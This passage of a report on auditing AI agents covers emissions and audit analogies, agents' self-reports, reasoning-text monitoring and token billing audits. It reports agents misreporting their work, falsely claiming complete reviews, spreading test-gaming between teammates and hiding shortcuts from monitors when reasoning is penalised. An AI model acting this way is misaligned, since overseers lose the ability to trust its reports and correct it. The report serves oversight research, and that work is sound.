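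Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered Gujarat's model but changed nothing. In August 2025, the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that require random assignment of auditors. But the rules also let auditors accept work assigned by the company they will audit, and they leave fees to later guidelines. They make an agency responsible for monitoring auditors' performance but do not specify that it use back-checks. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not address the conflict of interest that payment can create. It also reports that 5,671 of the 11,562 posts at state pollution boards were vacant, which leaves fewer people to act on what auditors find. The environment minister has since presented the audits as a way to curb illegal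 mining, according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026).

### Cars that ran clean only during tests

Honest auditors can still get a false result if what they are testing behaves differently during the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during it. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the California Air Resources Board's 2015 press release *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

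The official test followed a fixed procedure in a laboratory, with the car on rollers, so the car's software could easily recognise it. According to the violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*, the software used the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and paying its staff differently would not have exposed the fraud.

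Driving Volkswagen diesels on ordinary roads revealed their excess emissions. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a nongovernmental organisation, hired engineers at West Virginia University to fit portable instruments to three diesel cars. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.* describes routes chosen to resemble driving in California's population centres, and a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The engineers also tested two of the cars in the California regulator's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times as much, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

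Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) delivered the results in May 2014. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the regulators investigated and demanded an explanation. By then, affected models had been on sale since the 2009 model year. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* lists about 590,000 cars, a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion and another $1.5 billion in civil settlements. Thiruvengadam (2019) states in slides that the road study received about $69,000 and that luck played a major role in the discovery.

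Regulators then made their tests harder to anticipate. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would add screening for software that cheats emissions tests to its compliance checks. Europe was already preparing to add road tests to its approval process. ICCT (2014) published road data from 97 trips by 15 diesel cars. Members of the group designing the European test had supplied nearly all the European data.

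### Carbon credits and the world without the project

A carbon credit is supposed to represent one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. The project's developer sells credits to companies that want to offset their emissions, and a private verifier checks the claimed reduction. Duflo and colleagues list this as a market where the audited firm chooses and pays its auditor.

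*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined studies of 2,346 projects that had received carbon credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions. It estimates that less than 16% of those credits represented real reductions. The share was 11% for cleaner cookstoves, 25% for avoided deforestation and 68% for destroying the industrial gas HFC-23. The paper found no statistically significant reduction from Chinese wind farms or from changes in American forest management.

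These figures do not show how much of the problem comes from the way developers pay verifiers. A credit depends on a comparison with what would have happened without the project. A meter can show how much electricity a wind farm produced, but not whether the developer would have built it without the credits. Even a careful, independent verifier would approve too many credits if the official formula for this comparison were generous.

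Auditors face the same difficulty in detecting needless computation by an AI agent, because nobody can observe the shorter run that might have been enough. Changing who pays the auditor will not solve this, but other agents' runs on similar tasks could provide a rough comparison.

### Sensors, satellites and days without measurement

An auditor in Gujarat visits a plant on about three days a year, and the plant knows the dates in advance. Noise measurements had a similar gap. The legal limits differ between day and night, but in every case the national auditor checked, auditors had measured noise only during the day.

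Polluters can take advantage of gaps in monitoring. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, studied American air monitors that sampled only one day in six, on a schedule known in advance. Satellite data, which also covered the other days, showed significantly dirtier air when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped make the air cleaner on those days.

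Continuous sensors in chimneys remove the advantage of knowing the inspection date. Das (2026) reports in *Delhi targets 2,354 industries with tighter emission norms, APCD and OCEMS enforcement* that Delhi's 2026 plan for winter air pollution would require 2,354 industries to connect such sensors. But a chimney sensor sits on the polluter's property, and someone still has to compare its readings with other evidence. Satellites are outside the polluter's control, but they may detect the haze over a city without showing which chimney produced it.

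Better data may also change little until money depends on it. When Gujarat started a market in pollution permits, 344 factories in Surat already had continuous sensors, and the state randomly chose half of them to join. According to J-PAL, the factories in the market cut their emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest. Both groups had sensors, so the difference comes from the market, though the market could hardly have worked without the sensors.

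### Auditing agents on these terms

The Gujarat results suggest that an AI provider should not choose its own auditor. A regulator, an insurer or a group of customers could pick one at random from a list of qualified auditors, and the provider could not refuse. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where an auditor has to put work into learning a client's books. This probably applies to AI providers too, since an auditor has to learn each provider's log format, tools and permissions.

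Providers could pay into a common fund, which would pay auditors a fee fixed in advance. The fee has to cover the work. Having a language model read the 149 contract runs in the earlier sample would cost about $745, so an auditor who offers to do it for $200 is probably not reading them all.

The people running the scheme would also need to test the auditors. A second auditor could reread a random fifth of the logs, and pay could depend on agreement between the two. Duflo and colleagues also cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman to change something at random and see whether the person being monitored reports it. This was impractical in Gujarat because it would have meant polluting on purpose, but anyone auditing logs could add 20 with known breaches to the audit. An auditor who reported 12 of them would have a measured detection rate of 60%, and one who approved everything unread would have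 a rate of zero.

Volkswagen's software exploited a test whose conditions never varied. An agent might recognise a test from a published list of tasks, obviously invented names or an unusually tidy folder. Auditors should therefore build test tasks from real work, including its clutter, and change them often. They should also examine ordinary runs, because a provider or deployer could change the settings for the week of an audit. For example, a company that had cut its model's reasoning to save money, causing more hidden violations, could restore the reasoning for the audit and pass with a system its customers don't normally get.

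Emissions audits differ from audits of AI agents because an emissions measurement can be repeated. In Gujarat, a second team could sample the same chimney ten days after an audit because the plant was still running, and a car can be tested on the road again. An agent's finished run can't be measured again, and asking the agent to repeat the task produces a new run, which may go differently. If the provider's log omits that the agent opened the customer records, every auditor who relies on the log could wrongly conclude that it never did. The firm may have its own evidence, because its drive can record which files the agent opened. But nobody outside the provider saw how many tokens the model wrote.

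An auditor can still use fresh runs to detect false reporting in general. Suppose the provider's logs show visits to the customer records in 2% of runs. The auditor orders 200 similar reviews through ordinary accounts, using a drive that the auditor controls, and the drive records such visits in 20 of them (10%). If the true rate were 2%, the chance of seeing that many would be less than one in ten million. Either the logs are incomplete or the test tasks differ from ordinary work in a relevant way. But the auditor would not learn which past runs broke the rule, so a customer who wants to know whether an agent opened their record last March still depends on whatever evidence survives from that month.

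## Whether an agent's own account reveals its shortcuts

When the log is missing or suspect, the agent's own words may be the only evidence left of the run. An agent usually leaves two accounts of its work, a final report to the user and the reasoning text it wrote along the way. Reading them takes little effort and requires no special hardware or cooperation from outside services.

An agent's own account may be enough to reveal its shortcuts, because models often write down what they are about to do, even when it is forbidden, as the agents in Unfinished-Bench did. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published reasoning text that shows why a model obeyed an instruction not to use code, which a log of its actions would not show. The model wrote that there was "no penalty for using code", considered whether anyone would know, worked out that its tool calls were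 visible, and decided to comply.

Monitors can read such text automatically. In 2025, experiments by Baker and colleagues showed that a monitor reading a model's reasoning can detect cheating on coding tasks (summarised in Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI believes its monitor would probably have caught the agents that hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, if the monitor had been running at the time.

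### One call for fifty files

Final reports have a worse record. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compared what models promised with what their tool calls showed, in 13 experiments and 2,031 sessions. In its main example, which resembles the contract review, an auditor tells an agent to open each of 50 files individually, and the agent agrees but then handles all 50 in a single batched call. Six models had ten sessions each under the default wording, and none of them ever followed the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4 promised to follow it in all ten of its sessions.

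Small changes greatly increased compliance. When Shin removed the tools that allowed batching, compliance rose from 0% to about 75%. It reached 100% for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini, but only 24% for Llama 3.3. A single corrective message fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. Adding "do NOT batch read" to the request brought four of the six models to at least 90%, though GPT-4o stayed at 0%. Weak wording may therefore have been part of the problem, since the paper gives the default request as "check these files".

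Compliance also depended on the task. Models told to record a reason for each decision did so in 97% of sessions, but those told to mask personal data before analysing it did so in only 4%, even though they had no batch tool to use as a shortcut. Shin's explanation is that training rewards what models write. Recording a reason makes an answer look more helpful, while masking data before analysis does not improve the text.

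Nine volunteers then read the text from 29 cases, without the logs, and judged whether the agent had complied. Their agreement was 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The majority recognised none of the 15 compliant sessions. Random guessing among the three labels would have got about five of them right, so the volunteers were probably too suspicious. AI judges were right in 40% to 53% of the same cases on average, but a judge that called every session compliant would have been right in 52%.

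The study has one author, its raters were not experts, and the models it tested date from 2024 and 2025. It shows that agents can make promises they don't keep, but the rates it reports may not apply to current agents.

### How much a report can reveal

Shin also argues that no reader, human or machine, could reliably do better from text alone. The argument uses a theorem called the data processing inequality:

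1. The agent does something (*b*) and writes a report (*y*). A reader who sees only the report reaches a verdict (*v*).
2. The verdict can't contain more information about the agent's conduct than the report does. In symbols, *I*(*b*; *v*) ≤ *I*(*b*; *y*), where *I* measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.
3. If the agent would write the same report whatever it did, the report contains no information about its conduct. *I*(*b*; *y*) is then zero, and so is *I*(*b*; *v*).

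This is the same reason that nobody could tell the four contract runs apart from their identical tables. But the third step begins with an "if", and real reports often do depend on what the agent did. Suppose a share *w* of runs do all the work. The agent claims to have done it with probability *t* when that is true and *f* when it is false. The share of such claims that are true is

*wt* / [*wt* + (1 − *w*)*f*].

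If *t* equals *f*, this is just *w*, and the claim provides no evidence. If the agent makes the claim less often when it is false than when it is true, the claim is some evidence that it is true. The only way to find out how much is to compare reports with logs.

### Claims of a complete review

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with newer models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked 12 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to review sets of files such as software projects and mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to hold in full. A file counted as opened if the agent saw even one line that appeared nowhere else.

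Agents reviewing files left at least one unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In their reports on those incomplete reviews, they claimed full coverage in 52.8% of cases, did not mention the gap in 27.5%, and admitted it in the rest. A model judged what each report claimed, but the researchers measured coverage directly from the logs.

With these figures, *w* is 32.1% and *f* is 52.8%. Even if every agent that opened all the files said so, only 47% of the claims of full coverage would be true, so such a claim should raise a reader's confidence from 32% to 47% at most. An admission is probably more reliable, because an agent has little reason to say it skipped files that it opened. Some models admitted incomplete reviews more often than others. Claude Opus 5 admitted 25 of its 61, and GPT-5.6 Luna admitted three of 78.

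Agents that falsely claimed their review was complete missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file.

Agents sometimes report events that never happened. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button, claimed to see a confirmation that had not appeared, and added the supposed booking to a calendar.

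Asking an agent to be more careful can lead it to lie more. *The Agent Knew* (2026) regenerated final reports from the same point in a run, changing only the user's last message. A reminder to check the report against the actions taken increased the number of lies. Challenging a specific claim sometimes works better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) starts from cases in which a user questioned a claim and the agent conceded that it was wrong or unsupported. These cases leave out false claims that no user questioned.

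### When training punishes the admission

An agent's reasoning text may disclose shortcuts more openly than its final report, as long as training doesn't grade the reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to a model's reasoning text as well. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

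According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26% during training. The model had therefore not become better behaved. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same amount, then for every 1,000 at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from 112 to about 459. Anyone judging the model by how often it talked about shortcuts would have wrongly concluded that it had improved a lot.

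This run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable run at Google, where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. Baker and colleagues saw the same effect in 2025 when they added their monitor's verdict to the training reward. Models under strong pressure kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

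Google gives the accident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning. That removes only one source of pressure to hide cheating. Vaid cites work by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues in which models learned to hide it in their reasoning even though training penalised only their final actions.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A customer comparing such figures should check whether they count acts of cheating or admissions of it, because Google's run shows that one can rise while the other falls.

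### How faithful reasoning text is now

Researchers call reasoning text faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman describe three ways it can be unfaithful, and each needs its own test.

| Failure | What goes wrong | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model has already settled on an answer, and the text justifies it afterwards | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions it |
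| Scaffolding | Writing the text helps the model compute, but the words don't describe the computation | Alter the text, and see whether performance changes as expected |
| Hidden coding | The choice or order of words carries information that a reader can't see | Reword the text without changing its meaning, and see whether performance drops |

In the contract review, a model might write that it had compared the notice periods when it had in fact copied them from the template, and a monitor would find nothing wrong with the model's statement.

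Recent models have made monitoring harder. In September 2026, OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use GPT-6 Astra's reasoning text. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing out its reasoning, and it has more control over what it writes. Google found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible and informative. Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, but its internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have been improving. A model that can disguise its reasoning won't necessarily do so. The three companies also measure these things differently, so their results can't be ranked against each other.

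*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that training models to write shorter reasoning does not always make that reasoning less faithful or harder to monitor. The paper does not cover long agent tasks, because the models its researchers were able to train could not reliably complete them.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that an agent's reasoning also has to lead to the action it describes, so overseers need to check the action as well. Even perfectly faithful reasoning about opening the next contract would not prove that the agent opened it.

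Customers see at most a summary of this text, but Davies and Bearman want providers to give the full version to qualified outsiders. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has already received it from several developers under agreed terms.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

When agents work in teams, their accounts also influence other agents. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on programming problems that each contained a faulty test, which correct code always failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

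These results come from several experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only its own task | 7% |
| Its own task and a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed its acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

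The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but rejecting a cheat left the working method in the record, and a third of the agents that then saw a cheat copied the approach. In networks of 256 agents with no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Honest reports helped most when they came early. After a teammate warned them about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

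Agents often wrote in their reasoning that cheating was permissible because it had been accepted earlier. Vaid puts more trust in the experiments that changed only the label, because reasoning text can leave out the real cause of a decision. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. The gap shrank to 39% versus 32% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and all the tasks were programming problems that honest code could not pass, so the rates are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary office work.

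### Making honest reports worth writing

An agent's account is most useful when it gives an auditor something specific to check. "I reviewed all the contracts" is hard to test, but an auditor can compare a list of 50 file names, with the time the agent opened each one, against the drive's records. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes software that makes such comparisons after every session, using logs that the agent can't alter. This kind of check can catch an agent that reports searching a server region in Montreal when its tool call went to Ashburn.

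An agent's admissions are worth following up even without a log, so a provider's service agreement should not make them too expensive. Suppose a provider has to refund $2 whenever its agent admits to skipping contracts. If an auditor reads 5% of runs and catches 80% of the breaches in them, the penalty for a concealed breach has to exceed $50 before the provider gains by training its agents to admit breaches. With a refund of 50 cents, the penalty only has to exceed $12.50. It should depend on a mismatch between the agent's report and independent records, because penalizing the admission alone would reward agents for leaving it out.

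## Whether a customer can check what was consumed

A bill is harder to check than a list of opened files, because the provider's own counter is usually the only record of how many tokens a model wrote.

### How the bill adds up

OpenAI publishes a formula for the token charge. The customer pays separate rates for input (the text the model reads), cached input (text the model has already read and the provider has stored) and output, plus any fees for tools. The hidden reasoning text counts as output.

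In November 2026, OpenAI's price list *Flagship models* put GPT-6.2 Astra's rates per million tokens at $8 for input, $40 for output, $10 for storing text for up to 30 minutes and $0.40 for reading it again. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same input and output prices, and $0.20 for reading stored text again.

Reading text again matters for agents, because most models keep no memory between requests. The harness has to send the whole conversation each time. Suppose each of the 50 contracts is 8,000 tokens long and the agent opens one per request. By the time it opens the last contract, it is also resending the other 49. Over the whole run it resends 9.8 million tokens, although the contracts contain only 400,000. Suppose also that it writes 100,000 tokens, nine-tenths of them reasoning. At OpenAI's prices, and assuming that new text costs the storage rate instead of the ordinary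 input rate, the bill looks like this:

| Item | Tokens | Charge | What the firm can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts, first reading | 400,000 | $4.00 | It can count the tokens in its own files |
| Contracts, sent again | 9,800,000 | $3.92 | Nothing, unless it has the log of requests |
| Reasoning text | 90,000 | $3.60 | A total that the provider reports |
| Table and tool calls | 10,000 | $0.40 | The table, and the tool calls if it has the log |
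| Total | 10,300,000 | $11.92 | |

So at most $4.40 of the bill, or 37%, pays for text that the firm can count for itself without the log of requests. The padded run in the earlier example used 300,000 more tokens. If billed as reasoning text, those tokens would add $12.00 and double the bill, whether or not the model wrote them.

The figures for reasoning and visible text are invented, and the hidden share can be much larger. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills*, measured 25 to 46 reasoning tokens for every answer token in four OpenAI models of the time.

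Tools add to the bill. OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches and also bills for the text that each search feeds to the model. Searching stored files costs $2.50 per thousand calls, and a small container for running programs costs $0.03 per 20-minute session. An agent may also call other models. In OpenAI's "pro" mode, the bill combines all the model work behind one answer.

Customers can limit some of this spending. OpenAI lets them cap the output of a request, but a model can reach the cap while still reasoning, and the customer then pays without getting an answer. Anthropic has a similar cap, but according to its *adaptive thinking*, the cap applies to each request, not to a whole series of tool calls. With a cap of 10,000 tokens and 51 requests, the agent could still write 510,000 tokens, which would cost $20.40. Customers can also choose an effort level, but according to Anthropic's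 *Steering thinking*, the model decides whether to think and how much.

Afterwards, the customer can use the exports described in OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* to break down its spending by project, user and model. This helps a firm find out which department incurred the costs, but it doesn't verify the amount of usage billed, because the exports and the invoice come from the same company.

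A firm that doubts its bill may suspect a false usage count, unnecessary work or the use of a cheaper model than the one it ordered, and it needs different evidence to check each of these.

### Was the count true?

Even visible text can have more than one token count. A model might write "Morocco" as one token, but the same word can also be split into three. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this example to show how a provider could return the correct text and still charge for more tokens than the model generated.

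Its remedy is a statistical test that an auditor applies to one answer after another. The test uses martingales, mathematical models of fair betting. In a toy version, an honest provider's count is equally likely to fall above or below some expected value. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 after a high count and by 0.5 after a low one. If the provider is honest, the stake stays at 1 on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Eight high counts in a row would bring it to 25.6, and the auditor could stop there and accuse the provider. Unlike with an ordinary test, the auditor can check the result after every answer without increasing the risk of a false accusation.

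Hidden reasoning is harder to audit, because the auditor has no text to count. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoIn*, ask the provider to commit to the text without revealing it:

1. The provider turns each reasoning token into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and context, and hashes the list.
2. It hashes these fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one fingerprint remains. It gives that one to the auditor.
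3. The auditor picks some tokens at random. For each, the provider must supply the list of numbers and the neighbouring fingerprints that lead to the final one. For 90,000 tokens, that takes 17 neighbouring fingerprints.
4. Small neural networks judge whether the sampled tokens fit the passage around them and whether the passage has anything to do with the answer.

The fingerprints expose a provider that reports more tokens than it committed to, and the neural networks are meant to catch one that commits to filler.

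CoIn detected up to 94.7% of cases when there were three times as many fabricated tokens as genuine ones, but it detected 40.1% when there were only a tenth as many. Sun and colleagues argue that a provider gains little from such small inflation, but a small percentage added to every customer's bill could be worth a lot to a large provider.

Auditing more runs would raise the chance of catching 10% inflation. If audits are independent, five would catch it at least once about 92% of the time. But more audits also produce more false alarms. One of CoIn's neural networks rejected about 12% of genuine passages, partly because real reasoning often digresses. If whole audits had that false-alarm rate, five of them would wrongly flag an honest provider at least once 47% of the time. An auditor would do better to compare the share of flagged runs with the share expected from an honest provider.

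CoIn needs the provider's cooperation for every audit. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents PALACE, which needs less. The provider supplies sample questions with their full reasoning and answers. A small language model learns from these to predict the length of the reasoning from the question and answer alone. The auditor then compares the model's predictions with the counts on the customer's bills.

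In the result Wang and colleagues highlight, 63.81% of the predictions were within 33% of the true length, while none of the simpler methods reached 50%. For the contract review, any prediction from about 60,000 to 120,000 tokens would count as accurate, which corresponds to a charge of $2.41 to $4.79. That range is too wide to be useful for disputing one bill. Errors in both directions may cancel out over thousands of bills, so the method is better suited to finding a provider that routinely inflates its counts.

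Both methods rely on evidence supplied by the provider being audited. *Token Inflation* (May 2026) found that dishonest providers can therefore pass such audits while heavily inflating their bills. The study does not show that any provider has done this.

### Overcharging in real services

The clearest documented overcharges come from gateways, companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested ten unnamed gateways. They compared what each one charged for GPT-4o with the number of tokens it reported multiplied by its own published prices. Eight charged the expected amount. One charged $6.53 instead of $6.07 (7.6% too much), and another charged $11.09 instead of $6.81 (62.8% too much).

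The team didn't need any hidden text to find this, so any customer could do the same multiplication. That check would not show whether the overcharge was deliberate, and it would miss cases where the number of tokens is the problem. One gateway's bill exactly matched its token counts, but the gateway reported about 365,000 output tokens, while OpenAI's own service reported 201,000 for the same questions. The gateway may have counted wrongly, changed the instructions or used another model.

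Seven of the ten gateways recorded no cached tokens in this test. This costs the customer little for short questions, but in the contract review, paying the ordinary input rate every time the agent resent a contract would raise the bill from $11.92 to $85.60. Charging the ordinary rate would not be fraud if the gateway's price list offered no discount for cached tokens, but a firm comparing only the headline prices could miss the extra cost.

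Customer complaints are weaker evidence. In *Gemini-3-flash-preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer reports a call with 1,107 input tokens, 1,193 visible output tokens and a total of 4,598. The customer suspects that the missing 2,298 were reasoning tokens that an outdated software package did not display. If so, the charge may have been correct even though the customer had trouble seeing what it was for.

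### Was the work needed?

A provider can count every token correctly and still cause the model to write more than the customer needs. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that uses only the visible answers. The auditor sends each of 20 questions twice, once unchanged and once with an added request that should make the answer longer. A model running normally writes much more when the request is added. If something has already pushed the model to write at length, the request lengthens its answers much less.

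The team tried the test on four freely downloadable models. It raised an alarm 85.1% of the time, averaged over every level of tampering from none of the answers to all of them. It wrongly flagged honest services in under 2% of cases on average, although the rate reached 7.3% for one model whose instructions only told it to be helpful.

Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's models, and the test flagged seven. They say this does not prove deliberate manipulation, because they could not see how the services were set up. All seven were among the ten services selling GPT-5 series models, while the four selling the older GPT-4o-mini all scored zero. This suggests that the newer models may respond less to a request for length even when nobody has tampered with them. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help settle this.

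Agents can also waste tokens in ways that this test doesn't cover. Sun, Wang and colleagues list needless calls to other models, wordy messages between agents and irrelevant uses of tools. The line between waste and ordinary design is often unclear. If the agent in the contract review opened ten contracts per request instead of one, it would resend only 800,000 tokens, and the firm would get the same table for $8.32 instead of $11.92. But the provider might have a good reason for the slower method, such as the model making fewer mistakes. The firm could find out by trying both methods on a few contracts, if the provider lets it change the setting.

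### Was it the promised model?

Even when the token count is accurate, the provider may have used a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell well-known models in places where the official ones are unavailable. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers. Individuals without a clear public identity ran 15 of the services.

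The team examined three popular resellers in detail. On a test of medical knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of questions correctly through Google's own service, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. The team also compared answers from 24 of the resellers' models with typical answers from the official models, and 11 (45.83%) failed this identity check. An unstable service can give bad answers even with the right model, so Zhang and colleagues treat a failure as evidence of substitution only when the answers also match another specific model, and even then not as proof.

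Lin and colleagues found similar problems at the gateways. They asked 55 questions on mathematics, science, geography and recent events, and requested the reasoning steps and the answer in a fixed format. They then trained software to recognise 24 models from features such as accuracy, the number of steps and the length of each step. The software recognised 97% of the GPT-5 answers from OpenAI's own service. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers as GPT-5, depending on the gateway.

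Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember its assigned identity and a preference that the user changed midway. GPT-4o passed all 15 memory checks through OpenAI's own service but only six through one gateway. They could not determine whether the gateway had used a weaker model or had saved money by silently dropping the earlier part of the conversation.

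A dishonest service could also send just some of the requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit called IRIS that looks for this in the returned text. It estimates how much each answer reveals about the model behind it, and uses that to estimate how many questions the auditor needs to ask. It can also estimate what share of the requests went to the substitute, but only if the auditor has already profiled that model.

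Sometimes the provider announces the substitution. Anthropic says its less capable Opus models answer many of the biology and cybersecurity questions sent to Claude Fable 5.2, as a safeguard against misuse. An auditor who tested with such questions could mistake this published policy for fraud.

All these tests compare a service with a reference the auditor trusts, usually the model maker's own service, so they are good at catching resellers whose service differs from it. A customer who doubts the model maker has no such reference and would need the hardware attestation or proofs of inference described earlier.

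### Energy, water and emissions

Some customers also want to know how much electricity and water an agent used, perhaps for their own climate reporting, but the bill doesn't show this. Three companies published figures for chatbots in 2025. Google's were for the median text prompt in its Gemini app, Mistral's were for a 400-token answer from its assistant, and those from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were for an average ChatGPT query.

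| Company | Electricity | Water | Emissions (CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 watt-hours | 0.26 ml | 0.03 g |
| OpenAI | 0.34 watt-hours | 0.32 ml | Not given |
| Mistral | Not given | 45 ml | 1.14 g |

Mistral's water figure is about 170 times Google's, but its model may not use 170 times as much water, because the two companies counted different things. Google counted the water that cools its data centres but not the water used to generate their electricity. Its figures also exclude training the model, and its emissions figure takes credit for clean energy purchases. Mistral used a life-cycle analysis, which covers more than the data centre. Altman did not explain what an average query was or how OpenAI had measured it.

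None of these figures applies directly to an agent. If each of the 51 requests in the contract review used as much electricity as Google's median prompt, the run would use about 12 watt-hours. But the later requests contain dozens of contracts, far more text than the few sentences in a typical chatbot prompt, so the run could use many times more electricity. Storing text for reuse would reduce that amount, but only the provider can measure by how much.

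European rules don't give customers a figure for what one task consumed. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document, for regulators, the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Larger data centres in the EU also have to report their yearly energy and water use, but those totals cover whole buildings, which may serve thousands of customers.

### What an electricity meter does

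Households can't see electricity either, but they rarely have to trust the supplier's figure for how much they used. In Britain, an electricity meter may read at most 2.5% too high or 3.5% too low. Customers can read the meter at home, a seal makes tampering visible, and a customer who disputes the meter's accuracy can ask for an independent test. By comparison, PALACE counts a prediction as accurate if it is within 33%.

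An electricity meter can show how much electricity a household used, but not whether it needed to use that much. The meter doesn't have to record which power station supplied the electricity, because a kilowatt-hour is equally useful from any of them. But a token from a cheap model may be worth much less than one from an expensive model, and different models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. A meter for AI would therefore have to record the model as well as the number of tokens, and someone other than the provider would have to test and seal it.

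Data centres have electricity meters, so a provider's total consumption can be documented as well as a household's. But many customers' requests share the same chips, often at the same moment, so the provider has to calculate how much of the total one agent's run used. The customer has no meter to check that calculation against.

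## Whether anyone can show that data were not used

Data use is the hardest of the process properties to verify. To check a promise that an agent did not use certain data, a customer has to show that something did not happen, whereas a disputed token count at least gives them a number to test.

Much of the problem comes from gaps in the log. In the contract review, a missing entry for contract 31 counts against the agent, because its instructions required it to open that file, while a missing entry for the customer records counts in its favour. A single entry is enough to show that the agent opened a customer record, but only a record of everything it opened can show that it opened none.

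Even a complete log of the run would not rule out that the agent used the data. The agent may have kept notes from last quarter's review, or the model may have learned the material in training. In either case, the log would show no access to the data.

### The enzyme dispute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* described an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and picked out the enzyme, which is surrounded by repeated stretches of DNA. This layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

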